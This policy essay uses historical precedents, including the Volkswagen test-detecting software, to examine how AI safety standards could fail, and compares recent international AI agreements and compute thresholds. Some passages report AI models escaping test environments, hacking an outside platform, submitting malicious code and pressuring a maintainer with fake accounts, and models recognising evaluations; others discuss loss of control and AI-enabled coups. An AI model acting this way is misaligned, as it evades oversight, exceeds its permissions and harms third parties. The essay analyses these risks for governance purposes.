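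The Soviet build-up also had earlier origins. Podvig found that Soviet engineers had begun work on all three of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, although deployment did not start until 1974. Around the same time, Soviet planners set a goal of 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s. Norris and colleagues' estimate for 1983 is 6,270, so the Soviet Union seems to have about met the goal it had set before it signed anything. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry.

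A milder criticism is that the agreement left out the most important weapon, and that the negotiators knew it. In July 1969, Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons uncovered would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and that the government might fool itself into thinking it had accomplished something, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

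An alternative was to ban MIRV testing, which was probably verifiable because satellites and radar could observe test flights. Once testing was complete, however, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried, so the ban had to come before then.

Sources disagree about why the two sides never agreed on a MIRV ban. Kissinger's office, in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), blamed the Soviet side for proposing a ban on production and deployment while refusing the inspections needed to verify it. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and shaped their proposals so that no ban would result. The two explanations are compatible, and the briefing notes themselves present the absence of limits on the American MIRV programme as an advantage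 of the agreement.

The same notes urged officials to compare the agreement with no agreement rather than with an ideal one. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based launchers a year. Another five years at that rate would have added 1,000 more, and its new missiles carried between four and eight warheads each. But Podvig thinks internal factors, including the cost of converting silos, may have limited the Soviet programme anyway, so the freeze could have prevented much less growth than this.

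SALT I limited missile silos, a proxy that matched the danger well at first but less well as technology changed. A cap on training compute would have a similar weakness. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Those gains would weaken the cap as MIRVs weakened the limit on silos. The problem could be worse for AI, because nobody has established a ceiling for algorithms comparable to the limit on how much a missile can lift. The most warheads anyone had flight-tested on the American Poseidon missile was 14.

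### Iraq: inspectors checked what Iraq declared

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Member countries without these weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it is missing. This system is called safeguards. Before 1991, it measured whether the declared material was in its recorded location.

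Iraq had declared reactor fuel containing highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA had it under safeguards. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. Even then, according to FAS, Iraqi officials stripped uranium enrichment equipment out of two sites and refused to let inspectors into the places where they had taken it. Iraq issued a revised declaration in July 1991 but still denied what its weapons development centre at Al Atheer was for. Uncovering and dismantling the programme took six years and more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites, by the IAEA's count.

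The agency and its member states began reviewing the safeguards system in 1991. PNNL, an American national laboratory, divides the resulting measures into those the agency could introduce under its existing powers and those that needed a new legal instrument, the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997. The protocol entitles inspectors to more information and access so they can look for activities a country has not declared. It is voluntary (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Iran and the Additional Protocol*, 2015), and each country concludes its own version with the agency. A country with something to hide can therefore decline to sign, although its refusal may attract attention.

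The IAEA took on this extra work while its budget was barely growing in real terms, which it gives as a reason for making safeguards cheaper as well as better. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, inspectors had to divide the same hours between an old task and a newly recognised one.

Safeguards may have affected how Iraq sought a bomb, though they did not lead it to seek one. A government that knows inspectors are counting its declared uranium has reason to enrich other uranium in secret. But Iraq also had another reason for secrecy. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had built in the open.

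There is also little sign that clean inspection reports led other governments to ignore better evidence. According to the IAEA's account, the press had speculated about secret activities for years, but no hard information was available, and national governments held what little information there was. Their intelligence services had also missed most of the programme. More careful inspections of the same buildings would probably not have helped, because the *Review* attributes the main limitations to the safeguards system itself and only secondary ones to how the agency carried it out.

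Safeguards on Iraq's declared material did cover a real route to a bomb, though they left another open. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel and make a single weapon. The Gulf War interrupted that effort.

In this case the proxy had never matched the danger, because inspectors could learn almost nothing about undeclared uranium from even a perfect account of declared uranium. That was as true in 1975 as in 1990. Inspectors can do more when a government cooperates, as South Africa's did. It had secretly dismantled its weapons by 1991 and admitted to them in 1993 (SIPRI 2023), and then asked the agency to assess whether the programme had ended.

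An AI agreement would have the same problem as inspections in Iraq if it relied on developers to register their own data centres, training runs or accidents. An inspector could confirm that every registered training run was below the limit and learn nothing about unregistered ones. Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites, which Iraq accepted only after a military defeat. Governments are likely to resist such visits to protect military sites, and companies to protect trade secrets.

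### Basel: the same mortgages, with less capital

A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders rather than its depositors or lenders. Because banks lend to one another, one failure can bring down others. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, agreed on a common minimum for bank capital. The accord was not legally binding, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote it into their rules. It is therefore a close precedent for a voluntary AI standard that becomes law country by country.

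The accord, now called Basel I, measured a bank's safety by comparing its capital with its risk-weighted assets. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness, and needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the total. Ordinary home loans had a weight of 50 per cent. Mortgage securities are claims on the payments from a large pool of home loans. From 2002, American regulators gave a weight of only 20 per cent to privately issued mortgage securities with one of the two highest credit ratings. The last two columns of the table show the effect on a $100 holding.

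| Asset | Risk weight | Capital under the 8 per cent rule | Capital under Basel III's 3 per cent leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 50% | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Highly rated mortgage securities | 20% | $1.60 | $3.00 |

A bank that sold $100 million of home loans and bought $100 million of highly rated mortgage securities could cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million while still depending on house prices. The swap can make a bank safer, because the holders of lower-rated securities from the same pool take the first losses, but the reduced capital is adequate only if the ratings are right. A 2 per cent fall in the value of the securities would cost the bank $2 million, more than the capital it was required to hold against them.

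Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, made credit ratings part of the international rules. For banks that used its more advanced method, the weight on the securities rated safest could be as low as 7 per cent, or 56 cents of capital per $100. American house prices then fell, and the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Capital ratios were little help in predicting failure. The investment bank Lehman Brothers announced a ratio of about 11 per cent days before it collapsed in September 2008, when the international minimum on that measure was 4 per cent.

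Basel III, agreed in 2010, added a leverage ratio. Whatever the risk weights, a bank must have capital equal to at least 3 per cent of its total exposure, which includes many commitments that are not on its balance sheet. Only higher-quality capital counts, whereas up to half of the old 8 per cent could be weaker forms, such as certain long-term debts. Banks had to publish the ratio from 2015 and meet it from 2018.

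The committee also kept the risk weights. A leverage ratio on its own treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, so a bank under pressure to earn more would have reason to replace the bond with the loan. Risk weights discourage that swap, and the leverage ratio limits the damage if the weights are wrong.

Basel was at most one of several causes of the crisis. House prices had risen far beyond what many borrowers could afford, lenders had stopped checking incomes, and banks were funding long-term assets with loans they had to renew every few weeks or even overnight. Basel II in particular is harder to blame because European banks were only just adopting it when the crisis began, and American commercial banks were still under Basel I with the 2002 change.

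Institutions outside the Basel rules also bought or guaranteed mortgage securities, which suggests that risk weights were not the main reason for the demand. The insurer AIG, for example, needed a government rescue because of its guarantees. The weights probably had more effect on where the losses fell, because they let banks, whose failure does the most damage, hold a large share of the securities with little capital.

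There is also reason to doubt that a leverage ratio would have prevented the crisis. American commercial banks had been subject to one since the 1980s. That ratio left out many off-balance-sheet commitments, which Basel III later included, but it covered securities banks held directly.

The Basel rules changed behaviour in a way that made credit ratings an unreliable measure of danger. Ratings had a long and fairly good record for ordinary company bonds. Once a high rating reduced a bank's costs, the rating became more valuable, and issuers designed securities to obtain it, much as chip makers have designed products to fit under export limits. The issuers also chose and paid the rating agencies. An AI standard that accepted a certificate from an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would create the same incentive. If many countries adopted that standard, they would also share the error,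 as banks around the world did when they bought similar securities for similar reasons.

### Diesel cars: clean on the rollers

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The European Union cut its legal limit on these emissions from new diesel cars by 84 per cent, from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.18 in 2009 and 0.08 in 2014.

Technicians measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. The test lasted about 20 minutes and simulated 11 kilometres of gentle driving at an average speed of 34 kilometres an hour. Every car followed the same pattern, which made the results comparable and the test predictable.

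By 2011 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had used portable instruments to measure car emissions on ordinary roads. Diesels built to the limit of 0.18 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre emitted 0.62 grams on average, more than three times the limit. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that a group of newer diesels averaged about seven times their limit of 0.08 grams. The following year Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it.

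From September 2017 the EU required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Routes, traffic and weather vary, so engineers can't prepare a car for one known sequence. The rule first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 0.168 grams per kilometre, and later versions lowered this allowance. It was controversial because it seemed to legalise part of the excess, but 0.168 grams was about a quarter of what the Joint Research Centre had measured on the road in 2011.

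Volkswagen's software, the best-known cause, accounts for only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Other manufacturers' cars also emitted far more on the road, and many of these cars reduced exhaust cleaning at temperatures outside the range of the laboratory test. The manufacturers defended this under an exemption for protecting the engine, but courts later interpreted the exemption more narrowly than the manufacturers had.

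Petrol cars took the same laboratory test, and the Joint Research Centre found that their emissions of nitrogen oxides on the road were generally within the limits, so the unrealistic test doesn't fully explain the diesel results. Diesel manufacturers had much more to gain from doing well only in the test, because cleaning a diesel's exhaust properly was expensive and could increase fuel use or require drivers to refill a tank of fluid.

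It is harder to judge whether the standard did net harm. Emissions per diesel car probably fell somewhat, but by much less than the limits implied. Meanwhile, diesel's share of new cars in western Europe grew from about one in seven in 1990 to more than half by 2011. Low taxes on diesel fuel were an important reason, as were policies to reduce carbon dioxide, which favoured diesels because they use less fuel. The falling limits also allowed governments to promote diesel while believing that its main drawback was under control. If that belief increased diesel sales, false assurance put more polluting cars on the road, which corresponds to higher exposure in the calculation about approved models. Nobody knows how many diesel buyers would have chosen petrol if they had seen the emissions measured on the road.

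The emissions test had always been too lenient, but most of the gap between test and road results came from manufacturers tuning cars to pass it, so this is mainly another case of a rule changing behaviour. It is also the closest of the four precedents to evaluation awareness, in which an AI model recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a laboratory, such as a steering wheel that never turned, and a model may pick up on similarly artificial features of a test. But engineers had to write Volkswagen's software, which left documents and people who could be prosecuted, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it.

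The European fix for exhaust testing suggests measuring AI systems in ordinary use, under conditions nobody can predict exactly. This works for exhaust because every journey produces some, but it would work less well for a rare and catastrophic failure, which might not occur in thousands of hours of monitoring.

### Cases picked because they failed

These four cases are in the literature on flawed standards because something went wrong, so they can't show how often standards fail. For the same reason, they can't show that easy-to-check measures cause failure, although all four used one. Finke does argue, in discussing when an AI agreement should relax its limits, that conditions that are easy to verify will generally be less accurate guides to the risk.

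Four failures can't confirm it, as an invented example shows. Suppose there have been 100 agreements, 60 of which used an easily checked measure.

| Type of measure | Agreements | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Harder to check | 40 | 8 | 20% |

Agreements with easily checked measures failed at the same rate as those without, even though they made up 60 per cent of the 20 failures. A historian who studied only the failures could mistake that 60 per cent for a warning about easily checked measures. Comparing the rates also requires evidence from the agreements that worked, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and from those that nobody has studied because nothing dramatic happened.

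Selection can also hide failures. Iraq's programme came to light because of a war, and the diesel gap because researchers drove cars with instruments attached. Other standards may be missing the danger they were meant to address without anyone knowing. A count of known failures could therefore be too low, whereas assuming that these four cases are typical could make failure look too common.

Choosing cases by subject avoids part of the problem. Wasil and colleagues examined five arrangements because they covered technologies with both civilian and military uses. The set includes agreements with inspectors as well as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none and under which a large secret Soviet programme went undetected. That contrast supports their conclusion that verification is essential, although five arrangements are too few to rule out other explanations. They also count the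 IAEA's inspection powers as a strength of the system. Researchers can therefore treat the same agency as a success or a failure, depending on the years and the question they pick.

New evidence can also change the accepted account of a case. Before the Soviet archives opened, an American analyst could reasonably have read the growth in Soviet warheads as a response to the gap in SALT I. Podvig's documents make that explanation much less likely. Records from Basel's negotiators or from car manufacturers might similarly change the accounts of those cases.

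Comparisons within a case are more reliable because they do not depend on whether the case is typical. AIG took on mortgage risk even though it had no Basel requirement. The same emissions test mostly worked for petrol cars but not for diesel cars. For an AI test, the equivalent questions are whether there is an easier way to pass than making the model safe, and how much a developer would gain by using it.

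## The texts: which dangers current international documents cover

The negotiators of SALT I knew that they had left multiple warheads out of the text, and any careful reader could have found the gap. Readers can check current AI documents for gaps in the same way. Six of these documents matter most for frontier models, and none is a treaty.

### Six documents side by side

The G7, a group of large democracies, published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023 for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to meet their legal duties under the AI Act.

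The other three date from 2026. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, completed its testing guidance in July. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 9 November, political leaders and company heads signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in Paris (full text in Government of the Netherlands, 2026). In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

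| Document | Parties | Legal force | Trigger | Required measure | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments wrote it for developers to adopt | Voluntary | "Most advanced" systems, with no figure | Testing throughout a system's life, public reports, sharing of incident information | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, models training other models, bias, disinformation, loss of privacy |
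| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Voluntary | Risk thresholds that each company sets for itself | A published safety framework, and a halt if risks stay above the threshold | "Severe risks", which each company specifies |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign | Voluntary route to meeting binding law | For the safety chapter, "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety framework, evaluations, reports on models and incidents | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
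| NAAIMES guidance | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | None | None | None (it recommends methods for automated tests) | None |
| September Call | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | None | Release of a frontier model, plus capability thresholds yet to be agreed | Asks for compulsory testing, outside experts and shared incident reports | Loss of human control, models escaping tests and breaking into real systems |
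| Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | None | "Frontier models", with no definition | Common evaluation framework, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, alerts | CBRN and cyber misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control |

Only the EU code has a numerical trigger, which is based on training compute. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own threshold, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions about whether to stop. The NAAIMES guidance lists no dangers because it deals with methods. According to AISI, France's institute in the network recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform. This is sensible, but it leaves whoever makes the decision to choose which dangers to test for.

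The lists have also changed over time. The G7 governments listed bias and privacy alongside weapons in 2023. The Paris Declaration mentions neither bias nor privacy, but it is more explicit about loss of control and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

The Paris text uses stronger wording on some subjects than on others. The signatories "commit" to complying with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires little in a country that has no such standards. Developers "commit" to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of. But they only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The signatories also "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

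The texts show what the parties were willing to promise in public, and which dangers they could leave unaddressed without breaking those promises. They are weak evidence of conduct, since a company may sign and change nothing, or stop dangerous training runs without having signed anything.

### Who did not sign

When the September Call opened, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories, and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

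Britain, France and Japan then signed the Paris Declaration, along with Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the European Commission had backed the Call but did not sign the Paris Declaration. The two groups therefore overlap less than their similar concerns would suggest, and the United States, China and India belong to neither.

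Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, so their promises cover some of the most capable American models even though the US government made none. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a government can leave a treaty.

The United States does take part in NAAIMES, whose guidance makes the fewest demands of any of the six documents. China is not a member, though Chinese developers have joined the Seoul commitments, starting with Zhipu AI in 2024. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If those countries come to depend on Chinese models, a standard based on the Paris text might not cover the AI systems their citizens use.

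### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have a separate arrangement. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two months later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

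Without a definition, each government must decide for itself whether an accident at one of its companies is worth reporting to its main rival. It will often have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment or the fear of revealing a new capability.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good to have. Trump added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

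The most specific commitment concerns war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Paris text does not mention this danger. But neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A requirement for human involvement is also easy to meet formally. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in every decision, but may not have enough time to reject a bad one.

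These talks seem unlikely to produce a common standard soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen while Xi urged coordination on safety. Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. The incident channel could still be useful without a standard, because a quick explanation might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

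### Danger before release

Several of these documents focus most on safety at the point when a model is released. The September Call proposes compulsory tests before launch, and the AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, some models that a company uses only for its own internal work are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be covered. This leaves some doubt about how far the Act applies to a powerful model that its developer never sells.

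A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reportedly escaped from its internal testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a rival AI platform, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. That month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

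Both events happened during testing, and most of the documents ask for more testing. A standard that requires more dangerous-capability tests without requiring secure places to run them could add to the risk. On 1 October, the UK AISI described changes to its own security. Its 12 October publication, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, covers the challenges facing frontier developers and the technical practices they most urgently need. It focuses on how organisations build AI, and testing the finished model may come too late to influence that stage.

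AI that speeds up AI research is another danger inside companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support tools for slowing development if necessary. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. The Decoder points out that the statement does not call for a pause and that its signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, disagree about much else.

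In November, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published evidence of such a speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company and the kind of task easiest to score. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

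A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a standard based on release. A company finishes training a model in January, gives it to its own researchers and submits it for a safety test in July. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company makes as much progress in those six months as it would otherwise have made in a year. By the time an examiner sees the model, it may have written much of the code for training its successor. Even a perfect test in July could not undo a flaw that the model introduced into that code in March.

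To its credit, the Paris Declaration addresses this period. Developers that signed it promised to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". They also recognised the need to monitor new capabilities in real time and to protect researchers who report problems. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories saw value in sharing information about "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. These measures are a reasonable response to an escape like the one at OpenAI, because somebody could stop the model and warn others.

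These measures are less suited to the risk of AI accelerating research, which may produce no incident. A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone recognises when to use it, and there may never be an obvious moment in a laboratory where AI does slightly more of the work each week. The declaration also does not require companies to tell a government when they begin using a powerful model internally. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and need not arrange any before internal use begins. The G7 governments had listed models training other models as a danger in 2023, so the main weakness is in the measures, not the list of dangers.

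### The dispute over which danger comes first

Even a perfectly enforced Paris Declaration would disappoint people who think that it concentrates on the wrong dangers.

The case for putting misuse first is that people who want to cause mass harm already exist. Some of them lack only skill, which a model could supply by doing what they ask, without any new kind of machine behaviour. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists warned that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters and that models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. The usual reply is that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical experience, which gives the authorities other chances to intervene.

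Those who worry most about loss of control argue that it may be irreversible. After an attack, a society can investigate and improve its defences, but it may have no way to correct the mistake of losing control of a superhuman system. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The incidents of July 2026 make part of this argument more concrete, since models broke out of restrictions or attacked real targets without being told to. Neither incident shows that a model could keep control once people were determined to stop it.

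Other critics think both concerns distract from harm that is already happening. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that focusing on speculative dangers draws attention away from well-documented harms and human rights violations. Discrimination has identifiable victims today, and regulators can measure it, but they cannot measure a catastrophe that has never occurred.

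Dobbe also believes that certifying frontier models could never make them safe, because harm usually arises from how a model interacts with people and other systems. He warns about certificates with the example of a food company, the Peanut Corporation of America. It had a certification system, but when tests found salmonella, its chief executive ordered staff to repeat them until the result was negative. Nine people died. An AI developer could do much the same by retesting a model until it passed.

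Dobbe's 2023 claim that only science fiction supported fears of superintelligence looks weaker after three years of rapid progress, but his argument about context does not depend on that claim. A model that behaves well in a test can still produce unfair decisions if a welfare office uses it carelessly.

Concentration of power is a different worry, because it remains even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need their cooperation. A shutdown switch offers no protection if the people who control it are the ones seizing power.

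Humans could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, that dependence weakens, and institutions may serve human interests less well even if every decision to adopt AI was reasonable. CHAI's statement similarly warned that even aligned systems could disempower existing institutions. Critics can answer that voters may notice and use their remaining power to change course, but this is less convincing if the change is slow and each step makes people richer.

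These last two dangers are not among the EU code's four named risks or on the Paris list, although the Hiroshima code refers to threats to democratic values. They would be hard to add because nobody has an agreed measure of how much influence citizens have lost, whereas a test can show whether a model explains how to make a toxin. The preference for measurable things can therefore affect which dangers standards cover, as well as which proxies they use.

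Measures against one danger can make another worse. If expensive tests and licences leave only three companies able to build frontier models, misuse may become easier to police, but power becomes more concentrated. Publishing a model's weights spreads power but also lets users remove its safeguards. The developers that signed in Paris acknowledged that it was important to address the removal of safeguards while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but did not settle how to do both.

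Whether a standard targets the wrong risks therefore depends partly on which risks people think it should target. A model might always accept shutdown and refuse every request for help with weapons or hacking, but unfairly reject job applicants from one ethnic group. It would do well against the dangers listed in Paris and badly against those listed in Hiroshima. More data could help settle how likely each danger is, but not how to weigh a small chance of global catastrophe against certain harm to particular people now.

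People who disagree about which risks should take priority can still agree that a standard is bad if it fails at its purpose. For example, a test meant to detect help with biological weapons is bad if it misses most of that help.

There is more agreement about remedies than about dangers. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared *Pacing the Frontier* with three other open letters from 2026, including one on human rights whose 84 signatories came mainly from the global majority, broadly the countries outside the West. Few people had signed more than one of the letters, yet all four treated independent oversight as essential and three called for shared standards. An outside evaluator with good access to a model could check it for biased decisions, help with weapons or hidden loyalty to its developer, but an evaluator with a limited budget would have to decide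 which to check first.

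## Measurements: how well training compute tracks dangerous capability

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose which models to examine, and lawmakers have mostly used training compute to make that choice. A compute threshold works well if the models above it are usually more dangerous than those below it. Most measurements compare compute with capability because harm is much harder to measure.

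### Estimating a model's training compute

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on every piece of text. For such a model, the standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each parameter, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition to predict a token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

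Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware gives a second estimate. Meta reported using 30.8 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, and each chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Meta used. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the total was 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates differ by about 16 per cent, which matters little because the main legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The larger problem is that most leading companies no longer publish the figures that either method requires.

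Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models, N is the number used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
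| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B but matched or beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model.

Laws also differ on which training compute to count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the legal text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A recital of the EU's AI Act also mentions the generation of synthetic training data, which may involve running another model extensively. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the EU's law than under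 California's. Neither California nor the EU can easily check the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

### Thresholds in force and in dispute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York use 10²⁶ in their frontier-model laws (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also required reports above 10²⁶. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a fraction of the size of a general one.

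The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is equally capable. California's definition has no such flexibility. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a "large" one as a frontier developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test can only narrow the law's reach, since a company that keeps every training run below the compute threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

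By late 2026, Americans were arguing over whether to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. Anthropic had been calling for this since June, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For the EU, by contrast, Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The same paper notes that the compute behind frontier models had been doubling about every six months while the EU threshold stayed the same.

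These proposals address different errors. Lowering the threshold helps if dangerous models are taking less compute to train, and raising it helps if ordinary models are taking more, though both trends can happen at once.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose that reaching a certain capability takes C₀ FLOP today, and that each year developers need r times less compute to reach it. After one year they need C₀/r, after two years C₀/r², and after t years:

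C(t) = C₀ / r^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold when r^t = 10. Taking logarithms gives t = 1 / log₁₀ r.

| r | Requirement halves every | Requirement falls tenfold in | Compute after two years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10²⁴ |
| 60 | 2 months | about 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

As the third column shows, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the change the Americans were arguing about, keeps a given capability subject to the law for 2.1 years longer if r is 3, but only about 7 months longer if r is 60.

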